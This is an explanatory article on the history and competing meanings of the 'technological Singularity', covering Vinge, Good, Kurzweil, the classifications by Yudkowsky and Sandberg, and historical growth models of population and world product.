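# The Technological Singularity: the claims the term covers and the place of AGI among them

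## Where does the idea of a technological Singularity come from?

The technological Singularity is an expected turning point in history, at which accelerating technology or greater-than-human intelligence would change the world so much that past experience would no longer be a guide. Writers agree on little else about it. Some use the term for a fast and still accelerating rate of invention, and others for the moment someone creates a mind more intelligent than any person, regardless of how fast invention was beforehand. Futurists took the word from mathematics and physics, mainly through the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, and its meaning has shifted several times since, often without comment.

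Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do, though definitions differ on how to measure this. Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in almost every field. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI develops better AI, which is then even better at developing AI.

### The word in mathematics and physics

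In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally, often because its value grows without limit. A simple example is 1/(T − t), where t is the present time in years and T is some fixed date. Ten years before T the value is 0.1, one year before it is 1, and one day before it is 365. At T the formula requires a division by zero and gives no value.

People often confuse growth along such a curve, which is hyperbolic, with exponential growth, which is eventually much slower. The table compares two quantities that both start at 1 and double in the first 50 years.

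| Year t | Exponential: doubles every 50 years | Hyperbolic: 100/(100 − t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 2 | 2 |
| 75 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 90 | 3.5 | 10 |
| 99 | 3.9 | 100 |
| 99.9 | 4.0 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 4 | no value |
| 150 | 8 | −2 |

The exponential quantity doubles every 50 years and never becomes infinite. The hyperbolic one takes 50 years to double the first time, 25 the second and 12.5 the third, with each later doubling taking half as long as the one before. These intervals add up to 100 years, so infinitely many doublings occur before year 100. (The −2 in the last row is what the formula gives past that date, and it is meaningless for a population or an economy.) Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* covers both cases with the equation X′ = gX^φ, where X is the stock of knowledge, X′ its rate of increase and g a constant. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential.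 If φ is greater than 1, X reaches infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. The right-hand column of the table has φ = 2.

The best-known hyperbola fitted to historical data describes world population. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) used 24 historical estimates to extend the growth of the previous two millennia, and found that population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population was then doubling about every 30 years. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) explains that, on the fitted curve, the doubling time would shrink to five years by 2016 and to six months by late 2025. The curve matched the real figures until the 1990s, then diverged from them. The exact day was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted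 doomsday for November 13, 2026*, and the paper's margin of error was five and a half years either way.

A formula that reaches infinity at a finite date can still be useful. Sandberg points out that it can fit the past and the near future well and stop applying later. The infinity is then a sign that some other process must take over before that date. He also complains that the word "singularity" has led people to suppose that the technological kind must involve a real infinity, and to dismiss it as unphysical. He notes that hardly anyone believes in literally infinite progress.

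Physicists use "singularity" for the centre of a black hole, where the equations of general relativity give infinite density and so stop describing anything. A black hole also has an event horizon, a boundary that light inside it cannot cross. The Long Now Foundation, a group that promotes long-term thinking, quotes Stephen Hawking's remark that both the laws of science and the ability to predict would fail at the singularity, and credits Vinge with applying the metaphor to human events. The metaphor contains two separate ideas. The first is a place where existing models break down, which is the singularity proper. The second is a line past which an observer cannot see, which is the event horizon and does not require any quantity to become infinite.

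### Forerunners, 1863 to 1965

The idea that machines might succeed people is much older than the word "Singularity". The English writer Samuel Butler described it in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to *The Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 1863, signed "Cellarius". He compared the rapid progress of machines with the slow progress of animals, and concluded that people were creating their own successors by giving machines ever more power to regulate themselves. Humans would become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and would probably be well treated. Butler expected this to happen "in the course of ages". Machines already helped to make other machines, but he could barely imagine them reproducing without humans, so his account lacks the feedback that would speed up the process. The letter ends by demanding the destruction of every machine. It is hard to say how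 seriously to take this, because Butler also calls a pocket watch a little animal and imagines a fertile union between two steam engines.

The word "singularity" entered this history in an obituary memoir of John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped lay the foundations of computing and died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. Ulam wrote that humanity seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life as we know it could not continue.

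Later writers have relied heavily on that one sentence. Ulam gives no date for the conversation and doesn't put the phrase in quotation marks, so the wording may be his own. The remark comes straight after von Neumann's worry that civilisation might stop valuing abstract science. It concerns ordinary technological progress and its effect on human life, not machine minds, although Ulam describes von Neumann's work on computers and automata elsewhere in the memoir. It is also unclear how mathematical the phrase was meant to be. In the theory of complex functions, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function approaches no limit, not even infinity. The function 1/(T − t) does not have one. As mathematicians, both men would have known the technical meaning, but they may have meant "essential" in the everyday sense.

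The British mathematician I. J. Good contributed the idea of machine intelligence in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He used the term "intelligence explosion" for the runaway process that would follow once a machine could design machines better than people can. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. Unlike von Neumann, whose claim was about the pace of change in general, Good was writing about intelligence and about who, or what, does the designing.

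### Vinge names it

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. By his own account, reprinted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he first used the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. The dictionary's earliest printed example is a short opinion piece he wrote for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, though its editors still ask readers for older ones. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge also calls the *Omni* piece his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". Some later accounts misdate the term. Sandberg, for example, credits an essay Vinge wrote ten years after the *Omni* piece with coining it.

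In 1983 Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He said novelists could therefore no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future, and that a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep its world intelligible. His use of "singularity" thus combined a cause, superhuman intelligence, with an effect, the failure of understanding. He based the plot of his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) on that effect. A few people come out of suspended time to find that the rest of humanity has vanished, and they do not know why.

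The term was soon used without the cause Vinge had given, superhuman intelligence. In a 1989 story in the magazine *Analog*, Marc Stiegler named Vinge but explained the Singularity as a time when technology changes so fast that the effort of keeping up overwhelms people. The passage, which the dictionary quotes, doesn't mention a superhuman mind, and it is closer to what Ulam reported in 1958 than to what Vinge published in 1983.

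Vinge restated what he meant by the term at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored in March 1993. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) called superhuman intelligence "the essence of the Singularity", and Vinge said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The essay spread widely online, and most later discussion starts from it. It is also the source of the lineage that histories of the idea now repeat. Vinge recalled in 2001 that he had looked for precursors while writing the essay, which put Ulam's sentence and Good's paragraph together about 30 years after they were written. He distinguished between the two, remarking that von Neumann seemed to be "still thinking of normal progress". Many who have since copied both quotations have left that remark out, which makes them look like a single tradition with a single claim.

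### Enthusiasts and institutes, 1988 to 2005

The idea found its first organised following among the Extropians, a loose movement of technological optimists named after *Extropy*, a magazine that Max More and Tom Morrow started in 1988. They were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, by Hibbert, Eder and colleagues, defines the Singularity as the period when progress is fastest. It reasons that inventions speed up later ones, as when farming feeds more people and so puts more brains to work, but that physical limits such as the speed of light must eventually slow progress down. The Singularity is singular in this definition because it happens only once, and nothing need become unknowable. The same answer separately describes Vinge's version as a horizon of foresight, and adds that such a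 horizon should recede as one approaches it.

The FAQ gave a date of about 2035, based mainly on computer hardware. It put the brain's computing power at 10^17 bits per second, around 50,000 times what the cost of hiring one engineer would buy in 1998. If price-performance doubled every two years, the gap would close in about 32 years. This calculation covers the price of chips, but not whether anyone would know how to program them.

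By then the ambiguity was bothering people inside the movement. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Hanson (1998) complained that people discussing the subject ranged too widely to examine anything, and he invited 34 people to comment, including Good. Thirteen did, and a two-week debate followed on the Extropians' email list that September. In his reply, *Singularity: Vinge responds*, Vinge (1998) reduced his position to two claims. The first was that superhuman intelligence is a plausible outcome of a few more years of technical progress. The second was that the progress it brings would be qualitatively harder to understand than past advances. Neither claim requires an intelligence explosion or a curve going to infinity.

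Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young writer on AI who was also on Hanson's list, tried to restore this meaning in a letter to the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal* in March 2000, after a contributor there had defined the Singularity by the rapid pace of change. In *Re: What is the singularity?*, a repost of the letter, Yudkowsky (2001) traces how the word moved from functions that go to infinity to black holes, then to failed prediction, and finally back to infinities. He admits he played a part in the last step. If computing speed doubles every two years and the computers then take over the research, the next doubling might take one year, then six months, then three. He and others had speculated "half-seriously" that the series runs to infinity, which by the arithmetic of the table above would happen within four years. People then began to apply the name to any graph that rose steeply, including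 world population, which has nothing to do with building better minds.

By 2001, Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The Institute defined the Singularity as the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, a definition Sandberg records in a footnote. This definition omits speed and unpredictability, and it changes the Singularity from a forecast into a goal people could work towards. *The Singularitarian Principles*, a text from the same community, accordingly defines a Singularitarian as someone who thinks creating such an intelligence is desirable and works towards it.

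Ray Kurzweil's bestseller *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) introduced the general public to the word in a different sense. Kurzweil bases his argument on long-run exponential trends in technology, which he groups under a "law of accelerating returns", and predicts human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045. He is confident about much of what happens afterwards, which is hard to reconcile with Vinge's view that we cannot see past the Singularity. Kurzweil's Singularity is also not a singularity in the mathematical sense, because exponential curves do not reach infinity at any finite time.

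### Philosophers, then executives

Academic philosophers took the subject up around 2010. David Chalmers's "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010) returned to Good's intelligence explosion and treated it as an argument whose premises one can accept or reject. In their introduction to the collection *Singularity Hypotheses*, Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012) defined the Singularity much more loosely, as an event or phase that will radically change human civilisation, and perhaps human nature, before the middle of the century. They named AI as one possible cause, alongside robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. This definition is broad enough to cover nearly everyone's view, which makes it hard to say what would count against it.

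Most recently, people who run AI companies have taken up the term. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published the essay "The Gentle Singularity" in June 2025, and in 2026 he, Elon Musk and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark each said that the Singularity had arrived or begun. Altman describes a continuous exponential curve with no decisive tipping point, so people can live through the Singularity and still go to work. By contrast, Vinge expected in 1993 that the post-human era would follow the event by a month or two, or perhaps a day or two.

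## Which separate claims does the word cover?

Altman and Vinge can use the same word for such different events because it covers several claims, and someone who accepts one may reject the others. Two classifications of these claims are now standard. Yudkowsky distinguished three schools of thought in a short 2007 essay, and Sandberg's review lists nine meanings.

### Yudkowsky's three schools

Yudkowsky's essay *Three Major Singularity Schools* first appeared on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog in 2007. He states a core claim and a strong claim for each school and names its advocates.

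| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. | Progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so people can forecast fairly precisely when a technology such as AI will arrive. | The futurists Ray Kurzweil and John Smart, and perhaps Alvin Toffler |
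| Event horizon | Human brains have produced all progress so far. Technology will soon improve on them, and the future will then differ in kind from the past. | Only a mind at least as smart as a superhuman one could know what it would do, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable. | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Minds smarter than any human could use their intelligence to make themselves smarter still. | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence shoots up to superintelligence before physical limits stop it. | I. J. Good, Yudkowsky |

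The core claims are much weaker than the strong ones. Someone can believe that change is speeding up and still think dated forecasts are worthless, or expect a very strange future without believing that nothing can be known about it. The strong claim about an intelligence explosion is that each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement, a threshold that Yudkowsky compares to that of a nuclear chain reaction. If 100 improvements lead to 90 more, and those to 81, the process dies out, but if they lead to 110 and then 121, it grows until something physical stops it. Both cases involve the feedback described in the core claim.

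Yudkowsky says that the schools' core claims support one another while their strong claims tend to conflict, and he objects to people who mash the schools together into "Singularity paste". He is more critical of a fourth meaning, "Apocalyptism", which people pick up third-hand. In this version, some nerds expect a huge event and treat it as their religion, but the event is unspecified, so there is no thesis to assess.

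### Sandberg's nine meanings

Sandberg took his list from the literature, and it reaches well beyond AI.

| | Meaning | What happens | Proponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it. | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart |
| B | Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of further technology. | Gary Flake |
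| C | Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop. | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| D | Emergence of superintelligence | Technology produces a smarter-than-human intelligence. | Singularity Institute |
| E | Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman intelligence puts the future beyond prediction. | Vernor Vinge |
| F | Phase transition | The world shifts to a new form of organisation, for example when posthumans or AI succeed humanity. | Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, Valentin Turchin, Francis Heylighen |
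| G | Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability, until a crisis changes the dynamics. | Didier Sornette, Geoffrey West |
| H | Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-shaped curve and passes from speeding up to slowing down. | Extropian FAQ, Theodore Modis |
| I | Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field reaches infinity in a finite time. | Few, if any |

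Sandberg finds three major groupings in the list: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. These are nearly the same as Yudkowsky's three schools. Sandberg doesn't assign every item to a group, but self-improving technology clearly belongs with accelerating change, since Yudkowsky gives it as the reason for the acceleration.

The third grouping combines a process with its result. Yudkowsky's school is about only the process, while the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Sandberg credits with first noting the groupings in 1998, chose only the result. The critic Tim Tyler, in *The Singularity is Nonsense*, quotes Bostrom's three definitions: "Verticality" (technology develops extremely fast), "Superintelligence" (someone creates a superhuman AI) and "Unpredictability". None of them includes a feedback loop, and machines could surpass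 people without one. In Sandberg's simplest model, human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year, so machines eventually overtake people without accelerating or improving themselves.

The remaining claims are phase transition, complexity disaster, inflexion point and infinite progress. A phase transition is a change in kind, as when single cells combined into multicellular organisms, and it may have happened several times before. Hanson treats the arrival of farming and of industry as earlier singularities. A complexity disaster does not require intelligent machines. In a model of cities by West and colleagues, wealth and invention rise faster than population, so growth heads towards a finite-time singularity. Resources run out before the city reaches it, and the city collapses unless some innovation resets the limits. Each reset delays collapse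 for less time than the one before.

The inflexion point comes from an equation for growth with a ceiling, X′ = r(K − X)X, where X is knowledge, K is the most that anyone could ever know and r is a constant. Growth is fastest when X is half of K. Yudkowsky dismisses this as a mere definition and asks what else makes the moment interesting. Sandberg notes that if the universe holds only a finite number of useful facts, new ones get harder to find as the known ones accumulate, which is a reason to expect a slowdown. But the equation supports Yudkowsky's doubt about the moment itself. Progress runs at 96% of its peak rate when X is 40% or 60% of K, so people living through the midpoint would notice nothing special. D. J. LePoire fitted curves of this kind to the history of physics and put the midpoint at 1925, which, Sandberg observes, would put the singularity in physics in the past.

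Sandberg can name only one possible believer in infinite progress, the physicist Frank Tipler, who predicted an infinite store of information at the end of a collapsing universe. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) distinguishes a "weak" singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a "strong" one, in which it approaches infinity in finite time. The paper bases its definition on the strong version because that version is unambiguous, even though almost nobody expects it to happen.

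An infinite value may also result from the scale used to measure progress. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the example of the time horizon, which the research organisation METR uses to measure AI models. It is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete reliably. The time horizon could in theory go to infinity, and it still wouldn't be clear that the model was as intelligent as a person. The paper shows that such a "completed" singularity is mathematically possible, but mainly to warn readers about how some measures behave, and does not forecast unbounded progress.

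Neither Yudkowsky nor Sandberg lists irreversibility, which has since become a common meaning of the term. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) quotes Musk and Altman, who both spoke in 2025 of an "event horizon", and explains the phrase as a point of no return. A black hole's horizon blocks both sight and escape, but in human affairs unpredictability and irreversibility can occur separately. For example, someone who has stepped off a diving board cannot go back but knows where they will land.

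### Vinge's essay, statement by statement

Vinge's 1993 essay contains most of these meanings within its first few paragraphs. He opens with accelerating change in technology, which he considers the main feature of the twentieth century. He returns to it when he bases his forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. But he treats this trend as evidence for the Singularity, not as the Singularity itself. Without superhuman minds, he writes, we would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

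Vinge expects the creation of superhuman minds, which Sandberg calls the emergence of superintelligence, to cause the great change. He sees four ways it could happen. Computers could become superhumanly intelligent, large networks could do so together with their users, people could work so closely with computers that the combination counts as superhuman, or biologists could improve the human intellect directly. Only the first clearly requires AGI.

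Vinge then makes two different claims about speed in consecutive sentences. He expects progress to quicken once superhuman minds drive it, which could be true even if none of them ever built a successor. He also sees no reason why they would not create still more intelligent entities, "on a still-shorter time scale". This second claim is the intelligence explosion, and Sandberg reads the passage as a restatement of Good. Vinge gives no equation for the process, and Sandberg points out that, depending on the equation chosen, it might reach infinity at a definite date or merely accelerate.

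Vinge then compares the event to the gap between humans and lower animals, which makes it a phase transition. He introduces the word only after this, calling the event a singularity because it is a point where our models "must be discarded" and a new reality takes over. He therefore chooses the name because of the prediction horizon, but the event he is naming includes everything he has described up to that point.

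Later in the essay he argues that nobody could prevent the Singularity, because every advance in automation gives its owner a competitive advantage, and a country that bans one only ensures that someone else gets it first. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a historical study of such predictions, counts this as one of the essay's three mechanisms, alongside constant acceleration and an intelligence explosion. The claim matches none of Sandberg's nine meanings, because it is about whether people could stop the Singularity rather than what the Singularity is.

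Vinge describes the essence of the Singularity in two different ways. He first writes that, for him, the essence is superhumanity. Later he imagines a future in which hardware stalls and no machine ever "wakes up", and says that such a world would lack "the intellectual runaway which is the essence of the Singularity". A superhuman machine that never managed to build a better one would fit the first description but not the second, and the essay does not settle whether it would count. Neither passage names unpredictability as the essence. This is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's statement that the event horizon is the original meaning of the word, although Vinge's 1983 piece, which describes an impenetrable transition, gives Yudkowsky better support.

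Bostrom raised a similar puzzle in 1998. He asked whether, if progress became extremely fast and superintelligence arrived but the future stayed predictable, there would have been no Singularity or one that Vinge had misdescribed. He recognised that this is purely a question about words, but until people settle it, they can agree about every event and still disagree about whether the Singularity happened.

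### Should people drop the word?

Some critics think the term should be abandoned. In *The Singularity is Nonsense*, Tyler argues that it suggests either that something becomes infinite or that something happens only once, and that neither fits what most futurists predict. They usually predict exponential growth, and an exponential curve looks much the same at every point, so no point on it is singular. In *Against The Singularity*, he adds that repeated redefinition makes the term hard to criticize. He says historians already call radical change a "revolution", and Good's term "intelligence explosion" suits the idea he finds reasonable.

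In the published debate *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, two futurists define the word differently. George Dvorsky, who starts out defending the term, first equates the Singularity with the intelligence explosion and later defines it as a blind spot in our ability to predict. Ramez Naam replies that the word means a division by zero. He also complains that its quasi-religious aura lets people invoke it as the answer to illness, poverty or climate change. By the end, Dvorsky agrees that it is time to retire the term, because it describes what we don't know rather than what we do. Bostrom (2014) also dropped the term in *Superintelligence*. He found that people had used it "confusedly in many disparate senses", so he wrote about an intelligence explosion and machine superintelligence instead.

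The usual answer is that speakers can keep the word if they say which meaning they have in mind. The discussion site LessWrong does this in its entry on the term, which summarises Yudkowsky's schools and then states that the site mostly means the intelligence explosion. A more ambitious defence comes from Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, who holds that all careful accounts of a Singularity by the middle of this century share three features: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. (The looser definition that he and his co-editors gave in *Singularity Hypotheses* left superintelligence out, he explains, because they took it as implied.)

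Eden's formula has more content than that earlier definition, but much depends on the word "careful". Neither a complexity disaster nor an inflexion point involves superintelligence. He also uses "discontinuity" for both a turning point in history and a limit on foresight. Eden adds that the term remains ambiguous between two scenarios that he considers opposites. In one, machines become superintelligent and may threaten human existence. In the other, people become superintelligent by merging with their technology. Vinge had listed both as routes to the same event.

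The replacement terms that critics propose are no less ambiguous. Tyler believes that the intelligence explosion is already under way, since computers have long helped to design computers and companies are self-improving intelligent systems. The explosion Good described, however, starts only when a machine surpasses people at designing machines. Stating the claim in a full sentence helps, and it then matters little whether the writer also calls it the Singularity.

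### The five claims

Neither classification includes AGI, although much of the current discussion begins with it. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that if progress towards AGI produces systems with human-level intelligence, those systems would themselves be able to develop AI that surpasses it. Vinge also writes, in a parenthesis, that if people can build a machine equal to a human, there is little doubt that more intelligent ones will follow shortly. Still, reaching the human level, exceeding it, and exceeding it through a runaway process are three separate achievements.

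The claims also call for different evidence. Data on past growth bear on accelerating change, but Sandberg thinks they can probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon. Stated separately, the claims that matter most to the debate are these:

- Accelerating change: technological progress feeds on itself, so its pace keeps rising.
- AGI: people will build AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do.
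- Intelligence explosion: intelligent systems will build more intelligent systems, with each step coming faster than the last.
- Superintelligence: there will be an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every field.
- Prediction horizon: people cannot foresee events beyond the arrival of superhuman intelligence.

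## Has technological change been accelerating?

There is more historical data on accelerating change than on any of the other four claims. Whether the data support the claim depends partly on what "accelerating" means. An economy that grows by 2% every year adds more each year than it did the year before, so it accelerates in absolute terms while its percentage growth rate stays the same. The percentage rate also rose enormously over the past ten thousand years, but it has not risen over the past fifty, at least in broad measures such as population and productivity, although computing improved extraordinarily fast for most of that time.

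### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The best-known argument for acceleration is Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution and sees the same feedback in both. Each stage produces more capable methods, which are then used to reach the next stage sooner. For example, engineers use existing computers to design faster ones. People also invest more in a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, which speeds up progress further. He concludes that progress grows exponentially and that the rate of exponential growth itself rises.

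Any particular method of improving a technology eventually reaches a limit. Engineers can shrink transistors only until they are a few atoms wide, so progress from shrinking them follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then flat. Kurzweil calls such a method a paradigm, and he argues that a new paradigm takes over as the old one nears its limit, so that the S-curves join into one continuing exponential. In 2001 he expected Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, to end by 2019, and he thought three-dimensional circuits would probably succeed it.

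His strongest evidence comes from computing. He plotted the computing speed that $1,000 bought, using 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. This speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. The machines belonged to five paradigms, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, and the trend continued through every change of paradigm. Economists who doubt the Singularity accept the general trend. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2015) reports that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2012.

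Kurzweil also gives a small mathematical model in which computing power per dollar is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, so both grow exponentially. He then lets spending on computers grow exponentially as well, which produces a double exponential, a curve whose growth rate itself grows exponentially. His equations do give this result when solved correctly, but the formula he prints has the square of time in the exponent, which grows more slowly. Sandberg asks why spending in this model follows a fixed schedule instead of responding to knowledge. If it did respond, the equations would reach infinity at a definite date. Kurzweil himself argues that better technology attracts more money, so his premises lead to a more extreme result than the one he accepts.

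### Twenty thousand years of progress in a century

Kurzweil's most quoted prediction is that the twenty-first century will produce roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. He derives this from his estimate that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If the rate is twice the year-2000 rate throughout the first decade and doubles with each later decade, reaching 1,024 times in the tenth, the total is 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years. The same method reproduces his statement that a century's worth of progress will take 25 years, since 10 × 2 + 10 × 4 + 5 × 8 = 100.

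This method inflates the total because it applies each decade's final rate to the whole decade. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the total is about 14,800 years. The total depends far more on the doubling time. With a doubling every twenty years, Kurzweil's method would give 20 × (2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32) = 1,240 years, about a sixteenth of his figure.

So the claim depends almost entirely on the estimate of one doubling per decade, which is an estimate of how often "paradigm shifts" of every kind occur and does not come from the computer data. Kurzweil observes that the first living cells took billions of years to develop, that *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands, and that by AD 1000 a major technological shift took a century or two. By 2001, he says, shifts such as the World Wide Web took only a few years. This comparison relies on a judgment that the Web and the cell belong on the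 same list.

### The dispute over charts of turning points

The forecaster Theodore Modis reached the opposite conclusion from a list of evolutionary turning points that he gathered from various sources. As Sandberg recounts, Modis estimated how much complexity each turning point added by assuming that the sooner the next one followed, the larger the increase. An S-shaped logistic curve fitted the data best and put the present about halfway through the history of the universe. Kurzweil replotted the same data and concluded that the rate of paradigm shifts was doubling every decade. In a 2006 reply, Modis criticised Kurzweil's method and questioned both the independence of the data and the assumption that technological growth accelerates.

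The same points can fit both an exponential and a logistic curve because a logistic curve starts out almost exactly exponential. When it has reached 1% of its ceiling, its percentage growth rate is still 99% of what it was at the start, and at 10% of the ceiling it is 90%. The difference becomes obvious only around the midpoint, where the rate has halved. If Modis is right that we are now at the midpoint, major turning points should soon become rarer, while Kurzweil expects them to come ever faster.

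Sandberg's own criticisms apply to both men. The data points are few, and recent events are better recorded and seem more dramatic than distant ones. People can easily pick events that suit their expectations, even unconsciously, and those who already believe in a singularity are more likely to try fitting curves that contain one. His most striking example is Gerald Hawkins's "mindstep equation", which dates fundamental changes in human thought. Each interval between these changes is a quarter of the one before, so the dates converge on 2053. Hawkins based the equation on five data points, and it put the sixth mindstep in 2021.

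Kurzweil agrees that each paradigm follows a logistic curve but denies that the whole sequence does, because each stage provides new tools and the environment keeps supplying new variety. He estimates that computing will not come near the physical limits of matter and energy this century. Data on individual technologies also give him some support. Sandberg cites 1975 work by Meyer and Vallee that found faster-than-exponential growth, made up of smaller logistic curves, in fields such as power, speed and typesetting. None of this answers the complaint about how people choose the events. Robert Aunger, who chose events by how they changed the control of energy, also found that the gaps between transitions had shrunk over the long run, but that they had stopped shrinking in the last century.

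### World population

Using population figures avoids having to decide which inventions count. They are also a reasonable gauge of technology for most of history, if Thomas Malthus was right that better techniques led to larger populations rather than higher incomes per person.

Kremer (1993) built a model on that assumption in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. He also assumed that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, regardless of population size, and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. Twice as many people then produce twice as many ideas. Technology's percentage growth rate is proportional to population, and population's growth rate is proportional to technology's, so population should grow at a rate proportional to its size. That rate is gp/(1 − α), where p is population, g is research productivity per person, and α is the percentage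 by which output rises when the workforce grows by 1%. A world of two billion people should therefore grow twice as fast, in percentage terms, as a world of one billion.

Kremer tested whether population growth rises in proportion to population, using 37 periods between one million BC and 1990. Yearly growth was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each additional billion people, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the model requires. Three other sets of population estimates gave slopes between 0.50 and 0.82. The early figures are very rough, but the broad pattern is clear. Population grew by less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC, by 0.037% a year from then until AD 1, and by 0.073% a year from AD 1 to 1600.

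The correlation could also arise if technology sped up for some unrelated reason and population followed. Kremer therefore looked at regions that rising seas cut off from one another after the last ice age. If population drives invention, the larger regions should have moved ahead. By about 1500 the Old World had 4.85 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and mainland Australia 0.026. Tasmania's density was similar to Australia's, but its people lacked boomerangs, spear-throwers and bone needles. On tiny Flinders Island, the last inhabitants had died out thousands of years earlier. The ranking by technology matched the ranking by land area, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. But these are only five cases, and the regions differed in more than size. When Kremer set his model to match the Old World, it predicted a density for the Americas that was about a sixth of the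 estimated figure.

The relationship between population and its growth rate broke down in the late twentieth century. World population grew by 2.0% a year in the 1960s but by only 1.8% in the 1980s, compared with the roughly 2.3% that Kremer's line predicts for the 1980s. Because of this slowdown, population also stopped following the hyperbola that von Foerster and colleagues had fitted in 1960, although writers disagree about when. Sandberg says that population has not fitted such a curve since 1970, while *End of the world in 2026?*, an online article on the 1960 model, dates the break to around 2000. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was still ahead of the prediction in 1994.

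Separating the size of the population from its growth rate resolves most of this disagreement. On a simple hyperbola that reaches infinity in late 2026, the growth rate is 1 divided by the number of years remaining, so it should have been 1.5% in 1960, 2.1% in 1980 and 2.7% in 1990. Actual growth was faster than that in the 1960s and slower by 1980. Because of the earlier faster growth, the population stayed above the curve for some time after its growth rate had fallen below the curve's.

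Kremer explains the slowdown in population growth by rising incomes. Past a certain income, people have fewer children, so population stops following technology. Population had therefore stopped being a good measure of technology, and the failure of the hyperbola is poor evidence that technology slowed down after 1970.

### World product

Total world product, the value of everything the world economy produces, is a better measure for the industrial era. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) used 54 estimates of it covering two million years. He found that three periods of steady exponential growth fit the estimates better than one continuously accelerating curve. His preferred model has an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for a hyperbola, which would have reached infinity in 2004.

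| Growth mode | Doubling time | Becomes dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 2020 |

The world economy has never doubled as fast as the 6.3 years Hanson estimated for the industrial mode. It was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote, which he explained by saying that the world was midway through a long transition from the farming mode to the industrial one. Growth should then have kept speeding up, but it did not. World product took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, according to Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. A rival model in Hanson's paper, a simple sum of four exponentials, fits the past almost as well and gives the industrial mode a doubling time of 15 years.

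Hanson then asked what would happen after another jump. Farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. If the next mode were faster by a similar factor, the economy would double every one to three weeks. He called these suggestions "fantastic", but added that a forecast of either earlier transition would have sounded just as fantastic beforehand. The timing is much less certain, with estimates ranging from 1976 to 2120 depending on what he assumed to stay constant from one mode to the next.

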